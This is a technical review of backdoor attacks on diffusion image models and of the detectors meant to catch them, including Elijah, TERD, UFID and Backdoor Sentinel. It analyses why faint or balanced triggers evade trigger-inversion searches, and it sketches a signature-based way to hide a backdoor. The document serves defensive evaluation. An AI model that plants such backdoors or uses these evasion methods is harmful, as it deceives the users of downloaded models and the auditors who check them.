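In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng took a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger had a bound of 0.1 and fine-tuned it on the whole clean training set for five epochs. Triggered noise still produced the target image, with an MSE of 0.0070 over 10,000 images. They call this similar to their main results, but the MSE of 0.0031 reported there came from a model with a looser bound. With a bound of 0.1, their models had an MSE of 0.0023 when the target was the hat and 0.0028 when it was the cat. If each generated image either matches the hat or misses it completely, fine-tuning raised the share of misses from about 1% to 3% (calculated for this reference).

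Clean examples never contain the trigger, so the training loss does not depend on how the network responds to it. The same is true of visible triggers, which An and colleagues found also survived clean fine-tuning. Five epochs of fine-tuning is also short compared with the 400 that Li and colleagues used to train their models from scratch. They do not report whether longer fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor.

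Adversarial neuron pruning, a method from research on image classifiers, disturbs a network's neurons to find the ones that carry the backdoor. In the version for diffusion models, the disturbed network should start to generate the target image, which exposes the attack. Li and colleagues tried this on one model with two learning rates and the largest disturbance that Chou and colleagues had used. The network collapsed and generated black or meaningless images, with an MSE between 0.19 and 0.28 from the target, a hat. It may only have collapsed because the disturbance was too strong. Li and colleagues do not report removing neurons and then testing the trigger again.

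With the DDIM sampler and a poison rate of 5%, clipping values to the range from −1 to 1 raised the MSE only from 0.0031 to 0.0035. At poison rates of 40% and 50%, the MSE did not change. In principle, clipping should do little against a faint trigger. It reduces an average shift of 0.2 to about 0.14, but it also narrows the spread of the noise from 1 to 0.72, so the shift stays almost as large relative to the noise (calculated for this reference).

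The FID results cast doubt on this test, however. Clipping left the FID identical to two decimal places for three of the four models and changed the fourth by 0.02. Clipping every noise value outside the range should alter nearly every picture, and it badly degraded a clean model's images when Chou and colleagues tried it with another fast sampler. Li and colleagues' program may have clipped only DDIM's prediction of the clean image, which would be a much weaker defence than the one they set out to test because that prediction mostly stays within the range anyway.

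### Elijah and the black images

Li and colleagues ran Elijah on one CIFAR-10 model with a bound of 0.2. Elijah recovered a noisy pattern unlike the real trigger, and noise with this pattern produced black images instead of the hat. The researchers conclude that Elijah "totally fails".

The recovered pattern was clearly wrong, but Elijah can flag a model without reproducing the backdoor's target. It does so if the pattern leads to images that are smooth and similar, as black images are. Li and colleagues do not report whether Elijah flagged the model. Black images are poor evidence of a backdoor in any case, because the unpoisoned DDPM that Han and colleagues tested also produced them from triggered noise.

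The search may also have failed because Li and colleagues train the network for deterministic samplers. As with VillanDiffusion's version for those samplers, the first sampling step should then reveal almost nothing about the trigger, so Elijah would have little to find even if the trigger were a bright stop sign. Li and colleagues do not report results for a visible trigger trained with the same loss, which would have shown how much the trigger's faintness contributed.

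Li and colleagues point out that Elijah does not apply to their inpainting attack. The trigger is in the photograph, and the starting noise is clean, with no shift to recover. A defender could search for a pattern in the photograph instead, but that pattern differs from one photograph to the next. The same variation defeated the simulated thief in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

### UIBDiffusion and a confusing pair of rates

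Han and colleagues tested UIBDiffusion on CIFAR-10 at seven poison rates from 5% to 90%. In their main results, Elijah detected none of the models. Its repair left the attack success rate at 100% each time, but reduced BadDiffusion's to zero.

The repair also damaged ordinary images at poison rates above 10%, where FID rose by 5 to 15. At rates of 5% and 10%, FID changed little. Han and colleagues attribute the changes in FID to the repair using a wrong pattern. A defender who relied on this repair could end up with a worse model that still had its backdoor.

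The paper's appendix does not quite agree with its main results. It states that Elijah "can successfully detect" both a stop sign and the paper's own trigger, but can reconstruct only the stop sign. This could be true, since Elijah can flag a model without finding the real trigger, but then the main results would be wrong.

In Han and colleagues' tests on invisible triggers, TERD accepted every input, including the triggered ones. They report this as a "true positive rate" of 100% and a "false positive rate" of 0%, figures that would normally describe a perfect detector. However, they use the first term for the share of clean inputs that TERD correctly passes and the second for the share of triggered inputs that it correctly rejects. For visible triggers, both rates are 100%.

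These figures come from TERD's test of individual inputs. Han and colleagues give no result for its test of the model itself, which a user would run after downloading the model. If TERD had perfectly reconstructed a trigger of length 1.80, the size that Han and colleagues measured, the input test would have rejected 82% of triggered inputs and 18% of clean ones (calculated for this reference). The pattern that TERD recovered must have been far from the real trigger.

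### TooBad with and without its limits

Truong and Le tested TooBad against Elijah, TERD and their own defence, PureDiffusion. They also tested one version without TooBad's limit on the size of each trigger value and another without its 20% limit on the share of nonzero values. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each defence detected. The greatest lengths were calculated for this report.

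| Trigger | Greatest length | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, stop sign | – | 14.8% | 86.2% | 100% |
| TooBad without the size limit | no limit | 10.2% | 76.7% | 100% |
| TooBad without the 20% limit | 8.3 | 3.3% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| TooBad with both limits | 3.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UIBDiffusion | 1.8 or 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Elijah's results are weak evidence about faint triggers, because in this experiment it missed 85% of the models with a visible stop sign. This conflicts with the near-perfect accuracy that An and colleagues reported for Elijah on VillanDiffusion. The 15% detection rate is close to the 12% that Truong and Le found in their earlier comparison, but the same team produced both figures. Training for deterministic samplers cannot explain the low rate, since Truong and Le used a sampler that adds fresh noise. The results for TERD and PureDiffusion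 are more informative, because these methods detected most or all of the models with stop signs and none of those with TooBad triggers.

Truong and Le also report that every defence has an accuracy of exactly 0% against TooBad and UIBDiffusion. Accuracy normally means the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that a detector classifies correctly. A detector that scored 0% would flag every clean model and pass every backdoored one, so a defender could reverse its results and classify every model correctly.

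The figure makes more sense if the test contained only backdoored models, but accuracy would then equal the detection rate. For TERD and the stop sign, accuracy is 90.8% and the detection rate is 86.2%. This is possible only if TERD also classified clean models and got most of them right, and its results on clean models should not depend on the attack being tested. Truong and Le may have entered zeros wherever inversion failed, without classifying any models. If so, the zeros are not measured detection rates.

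The 0% for UIBDiffusion may also depend on the poison rate, which the main paper does not give for the detection tests. In Truong and Le's tests, the attack mostly failed at low poison rates, and a backdoor that rarely works may be hard to reconstruct simply because the network has barely learned it.

### Why inversion misses faint triggers

Han and colleagues argue that existing searches can't approximate their trigger because it is "small and unstructured noise". The evidence is better for its small size than for its lack of structure.

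TERD's reconstructions of BadDiffusion's visible triggers were off by an average distance of 20.7, whereas TooBad's entire trigger has a norm of at most 3.7. A search with errors that large would therefore miss TooBad's trigger entirely.

The distances that Truong and Le measured fit this explanation. With all three defences, the patterns recovered for TooBad were between 40 and 41 away from the real trigger, whereas an empty pattern would have been only 3.7 away. The recovered patterns must therefore have been at least 36 long, about ten times the length of the trigger (calculated for this reference). The searches clearly failed to find the trigger, but a large distance does not show that a trigger is especially well hidden, because any large wrong pattern is far from every faint trigger.

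Even a perfect reconstruction might not have led TERD to flag the model. Its model test averages the KL divergence over all positions, which would give 0.096 for a white square 14 pixels wide but only 0.002 for TooBad's trigger at its greatest length (calculated for this reference). TERD compares this average with those of the patterns that the same search returns for clean models. Those patterns would have to be almost empty for such a small value to stand out.

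A trigger's structure could affect Elijah's search because the search starts from a point that favours bright, simple triggers. If the trigger is a white patch, an idealised network like the one in the two-value example treats about half of the search's first inputs as triggered. If the trigger is as strong as TooBad's limits allow and its positive and negative values balance, the share is about 3%, no higher than for clean noise (calculated for this reference). The first inputs then provide almost no information about where the trigger lies. A stronger trigger with balanced values would be just as well hidden from this starting point, so the trigger does not have to be faint.

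Removing TooBad's limits gives the most direct evidence that size matters. Without the size limit, PureDiffusion detected every model again, even though the trigger was still optimised by a program rather than drawn by a person. Removing the 20% limit had a much smaller effect. Truong and Le conclude that the size limit accounts for most of the stealth, and their results support this.

However, the experiment does not fully separate size from structure. Without the size limit, the search might produce a trigger with recognisable shapes, perhaps taken from the target. Comparing a very faint stop sign with a strong random pattern would separate the two better, but Truong and Le tested neither.

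Even the size of UIBDiffusion's trigger is uncertain. As suggested earlier, the program may have turned the trigger into a strong dark pattern, which would have negative values. Elijah's search starts from positive values, so it might miss such a pattern for reasons unrelated to invisibility.

Under any of these explanations, the model can still contain evidence of the trigger. The limit on input stealth requires a fixed trigger with a high ASR to be at least about four standard deviations long, so the network must respond strongly when its input moves that far in one particular direction. A defender who tried that direction would see the target appear. Trying directions at random would almost certainly fail, because in 3,072 dimensions a random pattern typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the trigger (calculated for this reference). The defender therefore needs a search guided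 by the network's response.

TERD's published loss rewards larger patterns. A defender could instead restrict the search to small patterns, start it near zero, and apply the same restriction to the clean models used for comparison.

### How much the tests can prove

Every result so far comes from a team that was presenting an attack. The tests were also small, as far as the papers describe them:

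| Tests by | Defence | Backdoored models | Settings of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning, neuron pruning, Elijah | One for each defence | Two learning rates for pruning |
| Li and colleagues | Clipping | Four | – |
| Han and colleagues | Elijah | Apparently one for each of seven poison rates | Original |
| Han and colleagues | TERD | Not stated | Original |
| Truong and Le | Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion | Not stated in the main paper | Not stated in the main paper |

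By comparison, the main experiment in *TERD* used 120 backdoored models for each attack. One miss in one trial is almost no evidence about a detector's overall performance, and even seven misses in seven trials rule out only detection rates above 35% at 95% confidence, assuming the results are independent (calculated for this reference).

Han and colleagues designed their trigger with Elijah and TERD in mind, then ran both defences with settings that their developers had chosen for visible patterns. Using the original settings reproduces the defences fairly, but it favours the attacker, who has adapted to defences that were not adapted in return. A defender who knew about this kind of trigger would change the search. The results are still a warning to anyone who downloads one of these tools and runs it unchanged.

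A control with a visible trigger is also important, because a defence that was installed incorrectly would give the same result as a trigger that evaded it. Han and colleagues show pictures in which Elijah reconstructs a stop sign and a grey box, so their copy of Elijah worked. For TERD, they mark the results on visible triggers as "replicated from" the original paper, which may mean that they copied the numbers. Truong and Le's stop-sign results provide a control for TERD and PureDiffusion.

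The most independent evidence comes from *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark whose team had no invisible trigger of its own to promote. It applied Elijah's repair to a reproduction of the bi-level attack, with these results:

| Attack | MSE before repair | Change in MSE | FID before repair | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | +0.34 | 18.2 | +0.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | +0.13 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
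| TrojDiff | 0.07 | +0.04 | 19.7 | +11.7 |
| Bi-level invisible trigger | 0.095 | 0.00 | 58.2 | −39.3 |

A successful repair raises the MSE, because triggered noise no longer produces the target. The MSE did not change for the invisible trigger, so the backdoor was still in place. The large improvement in FID shows that the repair did retrain the network and restored much of the image quality that the attack had destroyed, probably through the ordinary training loss it includes.

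This supports Li and colleagues' claim that Elijah fails against their attack, but the reproduction was poor. Its FID was 58, high enough to alert any user who measured it, whereas Li and colleagues reported values around 12. Roughly one triggered image in four missed the target (calculated for this reference), if a complete miss has an MSE of about 0.36, the value for BadDiffusion after the repair. The repair was also weak against TrojDiff's Hello Kitty picture, so resistance to Elijah in this benchmark is not unique to invisible triggers. *BackdoorDM* applied TERD's input test only to the three attacks with visible triggers, and the test made no mistakes on them.

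A newer attack, *BadRSSD* (2026), targets diffusion models that also learn image features without labels. Its developers report that TERD fails against it, partly because the changes that activate the backdoor resemble small, unstructured disturbances spread over the whole input. But their formula for TERD's search compares the model's output with the target, which the real TERD does not require the defender to know. They also write that TERD assumes localised triggers, although its model test includes a measure for triggers that cover the whole image. They may have tested a different method under the same name.

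### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

When one search for a trigger fails, another may still succeed. With unlimited computing power, a defender could run the model on every pattern within the attacker's bound and look for one that keeps producing the same image. Claims that a backdoor in a downloaded model is undetectable therefore concern what a defender can do in a reasonable time.

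Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier, and can then slightly change an input to embed a valid signature, which makes the classifier return whatever label the attacker wants. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original without forging a signature. The construction works with any classifier, but anyone who inspects the program may notice the added check.

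Goldwasser and colleagues' other main result covers a defender who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that draws the model's first layer at random and trains only the layer after it. The attacker replaces the random draw with one that conceals a secret direction, then trains honestly. Moving an input slightly along that direction changes the label the model gives it. Finding the direction, or even detecting that one exists, is as hard as solving a problem related to lattice cryptography that researchers assume no efficient algorithm can solve. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, based on a different hardness assumption.

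The secret direction resembles an invisible trigger because in both cases the defender must find one direction among thousands. But the proofs depend on how the attacker draws the random weights. The diffusion attacks train every layer by gradient descent on examples that contain the trigger, and this training is not designed to make the direction hard to find. Li, Han, Truong and their colleagues support their claims with experiments and do not prove that finding the trigger is as hard as a known problem.

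The signature construction would be easier to transfer. An attacker could add a signature check to an image-generating program and hide valid signatures in the last digits of the starting noise (this extension is this report's own). A customer who could only submit noise and see the finished images could not discover the check. Someone who downloaded the program could still find it by reading the code, so this method would not hide a backdoor in a published model, which the diffusion attacks aim to do.

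The history of classifier defences also suggests that a better search may help. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Neural Cleanse, an early inversion method, looks for an unusually small change that pushes inputs into one class. It works well against patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole picture. A later method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and another, UNICORN, searches both. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion reconstruct the trigger as a pattern in the input noise, so their failures don't show how well a search through a diffusion model's internal features would work.

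Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdoor Sentinel* that triggers are too varied and too well hidden for a defender to reconstruct accurately. Their detector instead compares the network's noise estimates at neighbouring sampling steps and looks for sudden changes. They define it for models where the trigger is part of a text prompt, so its success there does not show that it would detect a faint pattern in the starting noise.

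## Detecting a backdoor from the model's behaviour

A defender can also look for a trigger's effects without reconstructing the trigger. A backdoored model has to behave differently on triggered inputs, and the difference may show in the finished images or in the sampling steps. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares finished images, while *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang and colleagues) compares sampling steps.

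### Generating the image again

Guan and colleagues consider a company that offers a diffusion model as a service. The defender sees each input and the resulting images but has no access to the model's parameters. Their method, UFID, makes four copies of each input with a little added Gaussian noise, generates images from the original and the copies, and rejects the input if the images are too alike.

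This test relies on a difference in what causes the generated image. In ordinary generation, the starting noise determines the image, so changing the noise should change the image. In an attack, the trigger in the input causes the model to produce the target, and the rest of the noise matters little. Adding noise leaves the trigger in place, so the target should appear again.

To score the images, a standard image-recognition network, CLIP by default, turns each one into a vector. UFID then measures the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. For M images y_1 to y_M, the published score is

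Σ S(y_m, y_n) / (M(M − 1)), summed over all pairs with m < n

UFID sets its threshold using 20 clean inputs. It generates an image from each, averages each image's similarity to the other 19, and uses the highest average as the threshold. The score formula divides by twice the number of pairs, so identical images would score only 0.5 and might never reach that threshold. The program presumably uses the plain average.

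Elijah's uniformity score and UFID both measure how alike images are. Elijah uses a recovered pattern to test a whole model, while UFID tests one input at a time without needing a pattern.

### Where the variety comes from

Guan and colleagues multiply the added noise by 0.01, so each copy has a correlation of 0.99995 with the original input (calculated for this reference). With DDIM, where the starting noise alone determines the image, such a small change should produce almost the same picture whether or not the input carries a trigger. UFID would then reject clean inputs too.

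The DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the images generated from a clean input would differ even if UFID did not perturb the input. Guan and colleagues evaluated the two noise-triggered attacks on DDPM and reported no separate results for DDIM, so their experiments do not show that the perturbation contributes anything.

Their theoretical analysis doesn't show it either. A lemma states that multiplying the variance of the starting noise by ρ² divides the variance of the generated images by ρ². The main theorem assumes that clean and triggered images follow Gaussian distributions with variances σ_c and σ_b, and that σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ². It concludes that after the perturbation the variances differ by at least 1, because

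(σ_c − σ_b)/ρ² ≥ 1

The theorem thus assumes that clean images vary more, which is what the detector relies on. According to the lemma, perturbing the input even narrows the gap. The assumption also can't hold on the model's scale, because values between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, while the proof sets ρ² to 2. That setting corresponds to added noise 100 times as strong as in the experiments. The case for UFID therefore rests on its measured results.

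### Fixed images and whole classes

A backdoor with a fixed target image is easy to detect this way, because every successful triggered run produces the same picture and all the similarities are close to 1. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images are less similar because they show different subjects, such as frogs and lorries.

A backdoor that targets a whole class, which TrojDiff allows, should be harder to detect. Two generated horses can differ in colour, pose and background, so the similarity measure has to capture what horses have in common. Detection also requires the model's ordinary images to vary more than images of the target class do.

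Guan and colleagues tested all three of TrojDiff's target types. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the results with SSIM in place of the recognition network.

| Attack and target | CIFAR-10, recognition network | CelebA, recognition network | CIFAR-10, SSIM |
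|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| TrojDiff, fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, unknown class (digits) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| TrojDiff, known class | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The known class is the hardest target to detect in every column, but with a recognition network detection is only slightly worse than for the other targets. SSIM does much worse on horses, because their pixels rarely line up from one image to the next, but it still works on digits, which share a plain black background. With a recognition network, the result is lowest on CelebA because the ordinary images there are also faces.

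An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold would separate clean and triggered inputs almost perfectly, but UFID's own threshold does not. For TrojDiff's fixed image on CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues report a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Under the usual definitions, that recall would mean that UFID missed 6% of triggered inputs. But they also report a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.68 with an AUC of 1.00 for the same attack with a different recognition network, which is impossible under those definitions. Both pairs of figures fit if precision and recall are each averaged over the clean and triggered inputs. If so, UFID caught every triggered input in the main test and rejected about 12% of the clean ones (calculated for this reference).

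If one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, UFID would refuse about 120 harmless prompts or noise patterns from customers for every triggered input it caught.

UFID is also slow. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Guan and colleagues measured 0.82 seconds per CIFAR-10 image without it, 1.56 seconds with the extra images it generates, and 2.10 seconds with the scoring as well. *DisDet*'s histogram test is far faster because it generates no images.

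An attacker who knows about UFID can make the triggered outputs more varied. Guan and colleagues simulated this by mixing ordinary pictures into the target images during training. Detection gradually worsened, but the average MSE from the target rose above 0.15, and they concluded that the backdoor had failed. The average isn't enough to show this, because some triggered inputs may still have produced a perfect target while others produced ordinary pictures, as the attacker intended.

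### Prompts, and what later tests found

For text-to-image models, UFID appends unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt instead of adding noise. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed picture, but only 0.81 or 0.82 for an attack that ties the trigger to a particular object.

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) explains why backdoors with such targets are hard to detect. Earlier detectors are built on the assumption that the trigger determines the whole output, but an attacker may want to change only a patch or an object. Guan and colleagues found that their score barely separated clean from triggered prompts when an invisible character made the model generate bicycles instead of motorbikes. Adding a check on whether the image matches the prompt raised the AUC to 0.94, but this check can't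 be used on a model that receives only noise, because there is no prompt.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retested UFID on Stable Diffusion. Against VillanDiffusion, UFID caught 83% of triggered prompts with no false alarms. In the seven tests where the trigger did not produce one fixed image, it wrongly flagged between 38% and 68% of clean prompts. Li, Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but UFID's good result on VillanDiffusion suggests they ran it correctly.

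### Comparing neighbouring sampling steps

Backdoor Sentinel uses the noise estimates that the network produces during sampling. Writing ε̂_t for the estimate at step t, Wang and colleagues calculate

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

TNC stands for "temporal noise consistency", although a high value means that the estimates are inconsistent. The values follow much the same curve for all ordinary prompts, but triggered prompts make them rise sharply at certain steps, usually early in sampling. Wang and colleagues believe this happens because the model has to leave its normal path to reach the target. They base this explanation on measured curves and do not derive it from the attacks' formulas.

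The method is meant for an outside auditor who may not see the model's parameters. The company supplies a log of the noise estimates for each prompt under test, along with logs for 500 clean prompts. The auditor has to trust these logs, since a dishonest company could record them from a clean model.

From the clean logs, the detector calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the TNC at each step. It flags a prompt if any value exceeds

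μ_t + k_t σ_t

The factor k_t ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 at the steps where they vary least. A low factor would cause too many false alarms at the stable steps, and a high one would miss triggers at the variable steps. The detector checks only the noisiest 60% of the steps.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and included UFID for comparison:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Backdoor Sentinel: AUC | UFID: AUC |
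|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Replaces the whole image | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BadT2I, one invisible character | Adds a patch | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| BadT2I, a sentence | Adds a patch | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Personalisation | Turns a dog into a particular toy dog | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| EvilEdit | Turns a dog into a zebra | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Backdoor Sentinel is clearly better at finding small changes to an image, but it misclassified about a quarter of the prompts for the last two attacks. It adds little computation because sampling already produces the estimates it uses, while UFID needed 200 sampling steps per prompt in this comparison.

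The baseline must match the way the model runs. When users changed how strongly the text guided the image, detection became much worse unless the auditor had clean logs for the same setting. Deliberate attempts to evade the detector were less successful. Training the network to keep neighbouring estimates similar hid the signal but badly damaged the images. Training the backdoor only on the less noisy steps, which the detector doesn't check, gave an attack success rate of zero.

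### Repairing the model without knowing the trigger

Wang and colleagues can repair the model using a prompt the detector has flagged. A language model expands this prompt into 100 longer ones that keep the original text intact, so they all contain the trigger even though nobody has identified it. A clean model and the backdoored model then each generate a picture for every prompt.

Let x_t be the clean model's picture with noise ε added, x′_t the backdoored model's picture with the same noise, and c the prompt. The repair minimises

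‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_t, t, c), ε_θ(x′_t, t, c))

The first term trains the network to process the clean picture normally even when the prompt contains the trigger. The second pushes the estimates for the two pictures apart to disrupt the path towards the target. Training covers only the range of steps where the detector found anomalies.

After 50 updates, which took about three minutes, the average ASR of four attacks, not including VillanDiffusion, had fallen from 85% to 1.5%. FID on clean prompts worsened by 11% to 22% in three of the four models, but a 36% improvement in the fourth kept the average almost unchanged, at 42.4 compared with 42.9 before.

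### Why detectors for trigger words do not carry over

Many detectors for trigger words examine cross-attention, the part of the network that links each word to regions of the image. *T2IShield* (2024) relies on the "assimilation phenomenon", its name for the way a trigger makes the attention maps of different words look alike. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention to the prompt's end marker changes during sampling. An unconditional model takes no prompt, so it has no such maps. A text-to-image model with a trigger in its starting noise does have them, but there is no trigger word to dominate the others. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes T2IShield as limited to attacks through the prompt. It also shows that T2IShield can miss some of those attacks, because an attacker who retrains only a few blocks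 of the network leaves most of the attention maps normal.

### Invisible noise triggers and the inpainting attack

Nobody appears to have tested UFID or Backdoor Sentinel against an invisible trigger in the noise, or against the inpainting attack, which hides its trigger in the user's photograph. Guan and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty and a pair of eyeglasses as noise triggers. All five attacks that Wang and colleagues tested use words or characters in the prompt. The reasoning that follows is this reference's own, based on the published formulas.

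UFID should not depend on how faint a trigger is, because it compares only the outputs, and its perturbation is weak enough that even an invisible trigger would still work. The sampler is a bigger problem, because the bi-level attack trains the network for deterministic samplers. With those, UFID would probably measure as much similarity among clean images as among triggered ones.

The defender might solve this with a stronger perturbation, such as replacing the input x with 0.8x + 0.6ε′, where ε′ is new Gaussian noise. Clean noise would keep its usual distribution, but the images generated from it should now differ. A trigger of ±0.2 in every position would shrink in length from 11.1 to 8.9, which should still be enough to activate the backdoor.

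The signal might reverse for Backdoor Sentinel. Suppose a noise trigger leads to one fixed image and the backdoor works perfectly. The network can then estimate ε correctly from the first step, and DDIM mixes the same ε back in each time. Only the part of the estimate that removes the trigger changes, and for a trigger of ±0.2 it changes by at most about 0.2 per value over the whole run. In ordinary generation, the estimate keeps changing as the picture takes shape. The triggered run would therefore look unusually consistent, but the detector flags only unusually high values. A lower limit might catch such a trigger, though probably not one whose target is a varied class.

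The sharp rises that Wang and colleagues saw may come partly from text guidance, which magnifies the prompt's effect on the noise estimates. Unconditional models don't use guidance, and the inpainting attack largely cancels it.

UFID is also poorly suited to inpainting, because ordinary results for one photograph already look alike. A simpler check would be to compare the output with the photograph outside the masked region. In the published attack, the target replaces the whole picture, so the mismatch would be obvious. An attacker could avoid this check by choosing a target that changes only the masked region.

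*DADet* (Yu et al., 2025) presents a detector designed specifically for models that take an image as input. It checks for sampling runs that depart from the normal process and for outputs that are too uniform. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99% for backdoor attacks on data sets including MS COCO and CIFAR-10. DADet is therefore a more natural starting point for detecting the inpainting attack than UFID or Backdoor Sentinel.
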